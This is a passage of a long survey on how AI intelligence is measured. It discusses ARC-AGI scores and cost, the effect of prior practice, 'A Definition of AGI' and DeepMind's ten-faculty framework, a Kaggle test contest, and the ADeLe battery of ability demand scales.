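With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline represents the typical successful player, because it leaves out people who never finished a level. ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. It had expected action efficiency to still distinguish people from AI even after AI systems learned to complete the games.

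The number of actions measures only one kind of efficiency, and cost is another. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. On these figures the model was about 27 times as expensive, although the human figure is a fee for someone's time and the price of computing keeps falling.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost for this reason. On *ARC-AGI-1*, o3's score rose by less than 12 points when it used 172 times as much computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found that systems of similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. But Chollet's main formula counts information and leaves out cost. He mentions computing and energy efficiency only as measures that a tester might add.

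### Practice before the test

The formula counts practice, but the tests cannot measure how much practice a system has had. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good test should be impossible to practise for, and that its designers should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate more examples. The grid puzzles did not meet this standard. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the correct solutions, millions of times. The team that won the 2025 contest trained its model on artificial puzzles.

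*ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that the leading commercial models had seen a lot of ARC data too. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC's files use the same codes, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The foundation concluded that models had practised on the first two tests, deliberately or not, and that dense enough practice could leave them with little need to adapt to a new puzzle.

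In Chollet's terms, practice before the test adds to a model's priors. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in intelligence by his definition, depending on what their developers trained them on. Developers rarely publish this information.

The games offer better protection because most of them are hidden, and the designers made the hidden games unlike the public ones. A score of 99.9% on 55 hidden games is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra did not simply memorize solutions, but it could still have practised on many artificial games of the same type. The number of actions measures how much a model had to explore within a game, not how much it had learned from similar games beforehand. Many of the adult testers had presumably played video games, so they also brought experience to the test.

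### Small programs with high scores

Some very small systems do surprisingly well on the grid puzzles. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to the Tiny Recursive Model, which has about 7 million parameters and solves about 45% of ARC-AGI-1. Another prizewinner, CompressARC, solved 20 to 34% with no training before it received the puzzle. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

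In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that searches for short rules to explain the examples. It has built-in detectors for core knowledge patterns and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each.

These systems make it hard to treat an ARC score as a measure of general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model scored about nine times as high as GPT-4o on ARC-AGI-1, but it cannot answer a question in English. Like the ANALOGY program of the 1960s, it is built for one kind of puzzle.

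The small systems' scores come closer to measuring what Chollet wanted, because developers control how much data these systems receive. Vakde argues that ARC is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data, if one excludes language models and systems that rely on many artificial puzzles or on human design. A score is most informative about learning efficiency when the tester knows what the system has already seen, which is rarely true of the leading models.

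### What Chollet and his critics conclude

In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program with human-level results on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this claim highly speculative and compared it with the earlier hope that progress in chess would lead to broad abilities. He also conceded that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance on anything else, and proposed testing this with large studies of people and later of AI systems.

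Some indirect evidence supports a link. ARC-AGI-1 scores barely changed as language models grew larger, then rose sharply when reasoning models arrived, and those models were also much better at programming and mathematics. Faisal reports that the contest's organizers see the same abilities, including planning and exploration, in both the 2026 gains on ARC-AGI-3 and AI's recent mathematical proofs. A shared rise over time is weak evidence, though, because newer models are better at most things.

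*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on competing definitions of AGI, raises the possibility that ARC measures aptitude for a class of abstract puzzles rather than general intelligence. The small programs support this objection for the grid puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) instead criticizes the definition itself. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. For example, a doctor with thirty years' experience may learn new skills more slowly than a student and still make much better diagnoses.

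ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. After GPT-6 Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. ARC Prize designs each version around something that people can do and leading models cannot yet do well, so low scores at launch partly reflect its choice of tasks. These scores show a particular weakness but do not measure a model's overall ability.

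## Scoring AI against a list of human abilities: "A Definition of AGI" and DeepMind's ten faculties

The ARC-AGI tests cover one kind of ability. A broader approach is to list the mental abilities that people have and test an AI system on each. Two groups published such lists within six months of each other. A team led by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, adds up its results to give a single percentage, while Google DeepMind's researchers report ten separate results and no total. Both groups use "AGI" to mean a system that matches people across the whole list, so the term refers to a level of ability and not to the shared variance that Gignac and Szodorai wanted it to mean.

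### Levels of AGI

Both proposals build on *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They rated a system's depth (how well it performs compared with people) separately from its breadth, which could be "narrow" or "general". An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, and a "Competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

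*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. A general system needs metacognitive abilities, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification, but it does not need a body. Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models of the time as "Emerging AGI". According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, they judged that no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI.

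Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel later argued that breadth should have more than two values, and proposed five levels based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. Counting tasks still requires a list, which *Levels of AGI* did not provide.

### Ten domains at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its mental abilities. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who recalled how CHC theory got its name. The paper turns the broad abilities of CHC theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a system that passes everything scores 100%.

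Each domain has several parts, most of them with a pass mark. For example:

- Science is worth 2 points. A system gets both if it earns the top grade in two of three subjects (physics, chemistry and biology) in the American Advanced Placement exams for secondary school pupils.
- Arithmetic is also worth 2 points, and a score above 95% on GSM8K is enough to get them.
- Induction is worth 4 points. The researchers use two unpublished sets of Raven's matrices, each in a version with pictures and a version in words. For each version, a system gets nothing if it scores below the human median, 1 point from the median up to the 90th percentile, and 2 points from there.
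- Avoiding invented facts is worth 4 points, and a system needs a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than release a fixed set of questions. Graders can use the best tests available, with reworded questions to catch memorized answers. This should make the definition last longer than an ordinary benchmark, but two careful graders could give the same system different scores.

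They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a matrix puzzle | 0 | 7 |
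| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out the same shape after it has turned | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
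| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

"A Definition of AGI" scored a version of GPT-4 that could not process pictures or sound. At least 12 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over it come from tasks that involve pictures or sound, in vision, hearing and working memory. The other gains are mainly in reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing.

Both models scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage. The tester presents the material in one session and asks about it in another, typically after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, to separate this ability from working memory. The tasks include matching new voices to names, following a user's stated preferences and recalling the plot of a film. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, and a new conversation starts with an empty input, so without added memory, nothing from the first session is available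 in the second.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the 57% describes a system well behind the current ones. Newer models would probably score higher in reasoning, where GPT-5 lost three points. Two were for induction, and GPT-5.6 has since scored far above the 90th percentile on TrackingAI's unpublished picture puzzles. The third was for the Wisconsin card-sorting test, and the best models can now do the text version of that test as well as people.

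### DeepMind's ten faculties

The DeepMind proposal came out in March 2026. Its first author, Ryan Burnell, had also led the 2023 analysis that found three factors in 29 language models. The new framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that use several of the basic ones together.

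Burnell and colleagues propose testing a system on many tasks for each faculty. The test questions should be private, so that no system can train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format and in how hard people find them. A large sample of adults then takes the same tests under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults who have completed at least upper secondary education.

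The result is a profile with a separate percentile for each faculty. A system that outperforms 70% of the sample in reasoning and 20% in learning gets both numbers, not an average. Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the median in any faculty to struggle with some real-world tasks. They say a system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions from such a result. The profiles in their paper are of invented systems, and they report no results for real ones.

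The two proposals differ in most of their main choices:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the list | CHC theory | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science |
| Separate headings found only here | Mathematics, speed | Attention, metacognition, social cognition |
| Weights | 10% per domain | No total |
| Human comparison | Pass marks for a well-educated adult | Percentiles in a sample of adults with secondary education |
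| Tools | Off for many tests | Built-in tools allowed, with the same tools for people |

Counting speed as an ability affects the results, because speed accounts for 7 of the 43 points that GPT-5 was missing. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed matters, but they do not count it as a faculty because it also depends on hardware and network connections. They would instead measure it alongside every faculty.

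### What the Kaggle contest produced

Some faculties lacked good tests, so Google DeepMind ran a contest with Kaggle, its platform for data science competitions. Burnell and colleagues asked entrants for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026, and the prizes totaled $200,000.

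Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the prizes for executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes how he and a partner built it. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that starting the farm had been a critical mistake, then decided that it must finish what it had started.

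The battle games require a player to discover which creatures beat which, and some of these relationships reverse partway through. Qwen3-30B found a good match-up on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13, when the rules changed. It then stayed with poor choices. All five people who tried the games found them easy.

These failures are informative because the models could do the arithmetic and, in Claude Haiku's case, had even identified the mistake. But five testers are far from the large representative sample the framework calls for. zxsimon also doubts that scores on such games predict how well a model does real work, and notes that a different prompt might have produced better play.

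The contest left much to individual designers, as other entries show. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) tested executive functions with staff rotas, scoring each one against the best possible schedule. *Prajna-Bench* (raman369ai, 2026) tested the metacognition of seven models with 100 questions each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58 and GPT-5.4 second with 0.53. Rotas and farm games are both used to test executive functions, but nobody has shown that they measure the same ability.

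Information about the other winners is less reliable. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece, reports that GAUGE, which tests whether models recognize their own uncertainty, won one of the four grand prizes. It also repeats complaints from an online forum that an AI wrote another winning entry. The contest has added candidate tests for neglected faculties, but a DeepMind profile also needs human results for comparison and independent checks.

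### Which people count as the human level

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the phrase "better than the average human" doesn't specify which people, which tasks or what conditions, and these choices can greatly change a result. A system that reads French moderately well would rank near the top of a sample of American adults, most of whom do not read French, but only in the middle of a sample of people who do. *Levels of AGI* would use the second sample because it compares systems with skilled adults, while DeepMind's 2026 framework would use the general sample.

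Few people would score 100% on the Hendrycks scale, though Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, treats that as the human level when he cites GPT-5's 57% in *Do we already have AGI?* Someone at the median on both versions of the Raven's matrices would get 2 of the 4 points for induction, the same as GPT-5. Full marks also require competition algebra, multivariable calculus and top exam grades in several subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. They give no total for a typical adult, so we can't tell how far GPT-5's 57% is below the typical score.

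DeepMind's percentiles avoid this problem within each faculty, but combining the faculties brings it back. Half of people are above the median in any one faculty, but only about 13 to 15% would be above it in all ten if the faculties correlate at 0.60 to 0.65, as the broad abilities in CHC theory do, and scores follow a normal distribution. Under the same assumptions, around one person in 10,000 would be at the 99th percentile in all ten. A system that beats the median in all ten faculties is therefore more evenly capable than most of the people in the sample.

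Some critics reject the human standard altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people are not general in any formal sense, because their abilities are adapted to a narrow range of environments. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) agrees, and calls the Hendrycks definition inconsistent and too narrow for this reason. This is a fair objection to the word "general", but a weaker one to the measurements, since people can still want to know whether a machine can do what they do.

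### Weights and pass marks

"A Definition of AGI" gives each domain a weight of 10%, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is a convention. They chose equal weights because they did not know which domains matter most. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict other abilities well, which might justify giving reasoning more weight, but the paper does not assume that this holds for AI systems.

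Other weights would give very different totals. GPT-5 averages 90% of the available points in knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and 35% in the other six domains. The first four domains now have 40% of the weight:

| Weight on the first four domains | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 46% |
| 40% (as published) | 27% | 57% |
| 80% | 39% | 79% |

GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. However, the distance left to 100% depends heavily on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the ten scores with the total. Other researchers have proposed totals that penalize uneven profiles.

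The pass marks also hide differences in ability. A system gets 2 points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks. One that scores 79% on all five gets zero, the same as one that guesses. In visual perception, a system gets 2 points if it is proficient at at least one of five tasks and 4 only if it is proficient at all five, so GPT-5's 2 points could mean it is proficient at anywhere from one to four tasks. GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning is misleading for the same reason, since it missed every pass mark but solved most of the logic problems that Wu and colleagues gave it.

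DeepMind's framework avoids weighting the faculties against each other, but it still requires weighting the tasks within each faculty. For example, scores for planning, resisting impulses and switching approaches have to be combined into one percentile for executive functions. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding the task scores together or using a statistical model that estimates ability from the pattern of answers, and they ask for a margin of error with each result.

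### Memory outside the model

A developer can give a model a memory without changing its parameters by saving notes from each conversation and putting the relevant ones into the next. If GPT-5 with such a memory passed every storage test, its total score would rise by 10 points to 67%.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds of this kind, in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover a weakness in another. Their main example is a very long input containing everything the system might need, such as all the code in a large project. They argue that this takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and will not scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated context. They also object to relying on web search, which can hide both a model's unreliable recall and its lack of any memory of its own experience. They turn off external tools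 in the memory tests but would accept some additions, and they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how their products work and the parts may be impossible to separate. A test of the bare model would also be a poor guide to the product that people use. Their framework therefore measures only how well a system keeps track of information over time, not how it stores it. They accept that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, which is awkward because a person does not become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also recognize that web access would turn a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures searching.

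The harness dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed how much such rules can change a score. A system with saved notes would probably pass some of the storage tests easily, such as recalling a phone number or a shopping list. Notes would help much less with recognizing a voice or redrawing a diagram, unless the system also stored sounds and images. Reporting two scores, one with the added memory and one without, would be most useful, as ARC Prize now does for its games.

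### Whether a human list fits machines

CHC theory, which came from factor analysis, separates reasoning from mathematics because some people are better at one than the other. Language models may differ from one another in other ways, and in Ilić and Gignac's analysis, reasoning and mathematics did not form separate factors.

This matters if a domain score is supposed to predict how a system will do on tasks outside the test. It matters less if the list is only a checklist of what people can do, because whether a machine matches people on an item doesn't depend on how its own abilities are structured. Burnell and colleagues defend their list as a checklist of this kind. They think some human faculties will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and they note that machines have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They also say researchers still need to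 show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks.

A checklist can also be incomplete, and factor analysis systematically leaves out abilities that everyone has. A task on which everyone gets full marks cannot correlate with anything, so it cannot contribute to a factor. For example, almost every healthy adult can remember having had a conversation yesterday or tell that a cup still exists behind a box. A list based only on differences between people could omit such abilities, like the IQ tests that Dowe and Hernández-Orallo criticized.

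Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for this by adding tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as answering common-sense questions and judging whether an animated scene is physically possible. The memory domain is the clearest example of why such tasks are needed. Psychologists separate long-term storage from other abilities because some people retain more than others, but GPT-5 scored zero because it retained nothing, which is extremely rare in people. DeepMind's list is less likely to have such gaps because it also draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments, which can reveal an ability that all healthy people share, for example when an injury removes it. The list includes abilities as basic as detecting edges and judging depth, and it also includes forgetting outdated information, which CHC-based tests seldom measure.

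## Rating tasks by the abilities they demand: the ADeLe battery

The scorecards in the previous section mostly assign each test to one ability, although most questions need several. A physics problem may require reading a long description, knowing a law, doing algebra and ignoring irrelevant figures, and a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore rated each question on every ability before giving it to any AI system (*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, 2026). They called the set of rated questions ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". Their team includes Hernández-Orallo, who designed the C-test. They released a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

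### Eighteen scales

A demand level is a rating of how much of a given ability a question requires. ADeLe has 18 scales, which grew out of an earlier list of 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo helped to draw up:

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities | Attention and search; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts; finding relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
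| Knowledge | Everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; applied sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty | Volume; atypicality |

Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to finish the task. Putting ten easy sums in one question raises its volume but not its demand for quantitative reasoning. Atypicality is how unlikely it is that the question has already appeared in a book or online. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

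Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10 could answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question, one in 1,000 a level 4 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. They then used this tenfold drop per level as a rule of thumb for all the scales.

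Their formal definition uses groups of 10^l people, where l is the level. A question belongs to level l if at least one person answers correctly in 95% of such groups. When a share p of people can answer, the chance of at least one right answer among n people is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This probability reaches 95% at p = 3% for groups of 100, and at p = 0.3% for groups of 1,000. Level 3 therefore covers questions that between 0.3% and 3% of people can answer. The paper assigns each question the "highest" level that meets the condition, but larger groups always meet it more easily, so the intended level must be the lowest.

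### A language model as the rater

OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o gave 289,944 ratings to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. For each scale, it received a rubric that describes the levels and gives three example questions per level. About a third of the questions come from the MMLU-Pro exam, according to the item counts on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's project website, *ADeLe v1.0*.

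To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 questions, 50 per scale, with three people on each. They discussed large disagreements to reach a consensus. Their measure of agreement equals 1 when raters agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than random ratings would. The human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussion, and GPT-4o scored 0.86 against the consensus.

The raters may have disagreed more than these figures suggest. By the usual formula, two raters who always differed by exactly one level would score about 0.83, even though one level on these scales is meant to be a tenfold difference in how many people can answer. The human raters had also helped to develop the method, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would read the rubrics the same way.

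Another worry is that GPT-4o might give high ratings to tasks that are hard for it in particular. Of the 15 models tested, its results were the easiest to predict from the ratings. But when Zhou and colleagues repeated the work with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, in the paper's supplement, GPT-4o was still the most predictable. Ratings from a much smaller Llama model agreed less well with the human consensus (0.74) and gave somewhat worse predictions.

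### From a curve to an ability

To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues plot a model's success rate against the demand level on that scale. A model might fail a question with a low demand for logic because it needs advanced chemistry, so at each level they keep only questions on which no other scale has a higher rating. They then fit an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

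Here d is the demand level, k is how steeply success falls, and a is the model's ability, defined as the demand level at which success is 50%.

For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural sciences, 3,785 questions remained and the estimated ability was 4.3. If k were 1, the model would answer 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions correctly. Its average score on the 3,785 questions was 62%. Repeating the 699 level 5 questions 500 times would lower that average to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

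In practice the team reports the area under the curve, which is close to the level at which success falls to 50% for strong models but higher than that level for weak ones. With k = 1, a model whose success falls to 50% at level 1 has an area of 1.3.

The preprint has a simple example of how to use these numbers. Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The last row below adds the chance of success on each ability alone, assuming k = 1:

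| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Chance of success | 73% | 12% | 95% | 88% |

The model is predicted to fail because one ability, the second, is below what the task demands. Raising that ability to 5 would put every ability above its demand and should change the outcome, but raising the third would make no difference.

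### Findings for 15 models

The team tested six OpenAI models, five Llama models from Meta and four small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for the old Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

Scores on the knowledge scales mostly followed model size, consistent with Li's later finding that a model's size largely determines how many facts it can recall. Models trained to reason step by step did better in logical and quantitative reasoning, in finding relevant information and, to the researchers' surprise, in modelling other minds. Even the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters showed these gains. Reasoning models could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer and the others only 2,000, so the higher limit may account for some of their advantage.

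The result on modelling other minds is the weakest. It rests on only about 300 questions, and a check in the supplement casts doubt on the scale itself. If a scale works, models should succeed less often as the rated demand rises. The check looked at each scale using only the questions on which that scale was rated highest or tied for highest. The relationship was weak for modelling other minds, everyday knowledge and social science. For spatial reasoning, questions with higher ratings were no harder for the models.

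Zhou and colleagues also report that abilities grew little between the second-largest and largest models in the Llama and Qwen families. This is weak evidence that increasing model size brings diminishing returns, because the steps in size are small, from 90 to 405 billion parameters for Llama and from 14 to 32 billion for Qwen.

### What the benchmarks measure

The ratings can also test construct validity, the degree to which a benchmark measures what its makers say it measures. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions. On the scale for an ability that the benchmark is said to measure, the demand levels should average at least 2 and have a standard deviation of at least 1, so that the benchmark includes both easy and hard questions. On every other scale, the average should be below 2.

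None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. For example, MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its demands were both high and varied enough only on the attention and search scale. In a 2026 article about the method, the ADeLe Team listed the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks is meant to measure and those it does measure. They then divided the number of abilities on both lists by the number on at least one. SciBench, a set of university science problems, scored highest at 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero.

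The cut-offs make these results look worse than they are. A benchmark of only very hard logic problems would fail the first condition because its demands vary too little. MMLU-Pro fails on natural science knowledge, probably because its law and history questions need none and lower the average, but its physics questions may still be a good test of physics.

The ratings are more convincing when they explain why one model scores so differently on "reasoning" benchmarks. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logic and 4.2 in forming concepts. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and sometimes 5. It scored 59.1% on GPQA, which needs less reasoning than the easy version of OlymMATH but much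 more scientific knowledge.

### Predicting success on new questions

A useful ability profile should predict which questions a model will get right. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 18 ratings and unguessability. They compared these forests with two methods that use the text of the question. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained to predict success, and the other was a random forest based on word vectors (numbers that represent the meanings of words).

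The measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that a question the model gets right receives a higher predicted probability than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

| Basis for prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
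| Trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | – |
| Word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | – |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Volume, atypicality and unguessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The paper reports that both text-based methods lost much more accuracy on new benchmarks than the ratings-based method did. The ratings-based method also gave more realistic probabilities. On familiar tasks, its predicted success rates differed from the actual rates by an average of about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 for the trained Llama model. Once the ratings exist, training the forest takes about four seconds on a laptop, while the Llama model needed 300 hours on a graphics processor.

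The last row compares the method with a stronger baseline, in which GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. This single rating predicted results clearly worse than the full set of 18 scales on familiar tasks, but the gap was only about 0.05 on new benchmarks. Much of what the scales predict on new benchmarks is therefore ordinary difficulty. The most useful single scale was knowing what one knows, and a high rating on it may partly reflect how hard GPT-4o rated the question overall.

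### Independence from the sample of models

Zhou and colleagues call factor analysis "populational" because its results depend on which models are in the sample. An ADeLe profile uses only one model's answers, so testing other models does not change it.

This helps with tracking progress over several years. The researchers' favourite example is the disagreement between Burnell's three factors and Ilić and Gignac's general factor. It is weaker evidence for their case because the two teams also used different tests.

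Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still have jagged profiles, although the ADeLe Team think these claims are inconsistent. If every model is strong in law and weak in spatial reasoning, each has a jagged profile compared with people, but the differences between models may still follow one factor. ADeLe measures levels of ability, so it doesn't replace factor analysis for finding out which abilities rise together.

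The profiles still depend on the choice of questions, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement. This is because of how they select questions for each curve. A question rated 4 in both logic and mathematical knowledge counts towards both curves, so a model that fails it for lack of knowledge also gets a lower score in logic. Such questions are common in the battery. Ratings for forming concepts correlate above 0.8 with two other scales, though most pairs of scales have low or moderate correlations.

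*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (August 2026) ran into both problems when it applied the approach to jobs, using a battery of roughly 20,000 items. Raters could not agree on the demand for two abilities, including prospective memory (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped both. The other abilities tended to occur in the same items, and the researchers merged them into eight groups. The ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as the ratings predict performance. That makes the method more flexible, but it also means good predictions are not evidence that these particular 18 abilities exist separately in a model.

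### Levels that nobody has measured in people

The levels refer to the share of people who could answer a question, but Zhou and colleagues did not test the questions on a sample of people. Their own example suggests that some levels are very inaccurate. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look. The paper suggests a level of 4 for modelling other minds, which should mean that about one person in 1,000 can answer, but most five-year-olds can. If the levels on different scales are not comparable, an ability of 4 in modelling other minds may be much less impressive than a 4 in logic, and the shape of a profile means little.

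The February 2026 paper *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* tries to correct this. It keeps the 18 scales but uses a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly, allowing for schooling, forgetting, age, health and language. A question's level is the negative logarithm of that share. This gives all the scales a common unit, but the shares still depend partly on a language model's estimates.

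### Whether one ability can make up for another

In the four-ability example, the system fails because one ability is too low. But some abilities can substitute for each other. You can recognize a friend by face or by voice, and someone who has forgotten a formula may be able to derive it.

Zhou and colleagues tested a few simple formulas for combining the chances of success on the separate abilities. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. A geometric mean, which multiplies n chances and takes the nth root, gives low values more influence. The best of the three formulas they report lies between these two. Its AUROC was 0.757, compared with 0.741 for the ordinary average and 0.738 for the geometric mean. These differences are too small to strongly favor any one formula.

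All three formulas also penalise a single serious weakness too little. In the four-ability example, the ordinary average is 67%, the geometric mean is 52% and the best formula gives 57%, although the system should fail. The problem is worse with 18 abilities. If 17 are three levels above the demand and one is two levels below, the geometric mean is still 85%.

Multiplying the chances treats each ability as a separate requirement and gives 7% for the four-ability example. It also better fits the Qwen model's result on hard OlymMATH problems, where three abilities with a 50% chance each would give 12.5% and the model scored 13.3%. However, one benchmark is weak evidence, and the supplement doesn't report results for multiplication.

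The random forest predicted better than logistic regression (0.84 against 0.80 on familiar tasks, and 0.75 against 0.71 on new benchmarks). Logistic regression adds up the demands, so it always lets a low one offset a high one. Strengths therefore probably don't fully make up for weaknesses, but this evidence is indirect, because the forest may also have gained from other patterns that a simple sum misses.

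### Extensions and stronger models

Zhou and colleagues suggest using the profiles to send each question to the model most likely to answer it, or to a person when no model is reliable enough. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), other researchers apply the approach to propensities, meaning how a system tends to behave rather than what it can do. A favourable review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, is not independent, because one of the paper's co-authors wrote it, an interest the review declares.

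The first version of the battery is too easy for current systems. Zhou and colleagues concede that it has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models of early 2025 still answered many of those correctly. On some scales, these models' estimated abilities were above 5, beyond the range of the questions. To get these values, the team assumed that success would fall to zero at level 20. They gave this assumed point half the total weight in fitting each curve, and the scores of stronger models depend more on it.

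## Task difficulty for humans and machines, and generality as a separate measure

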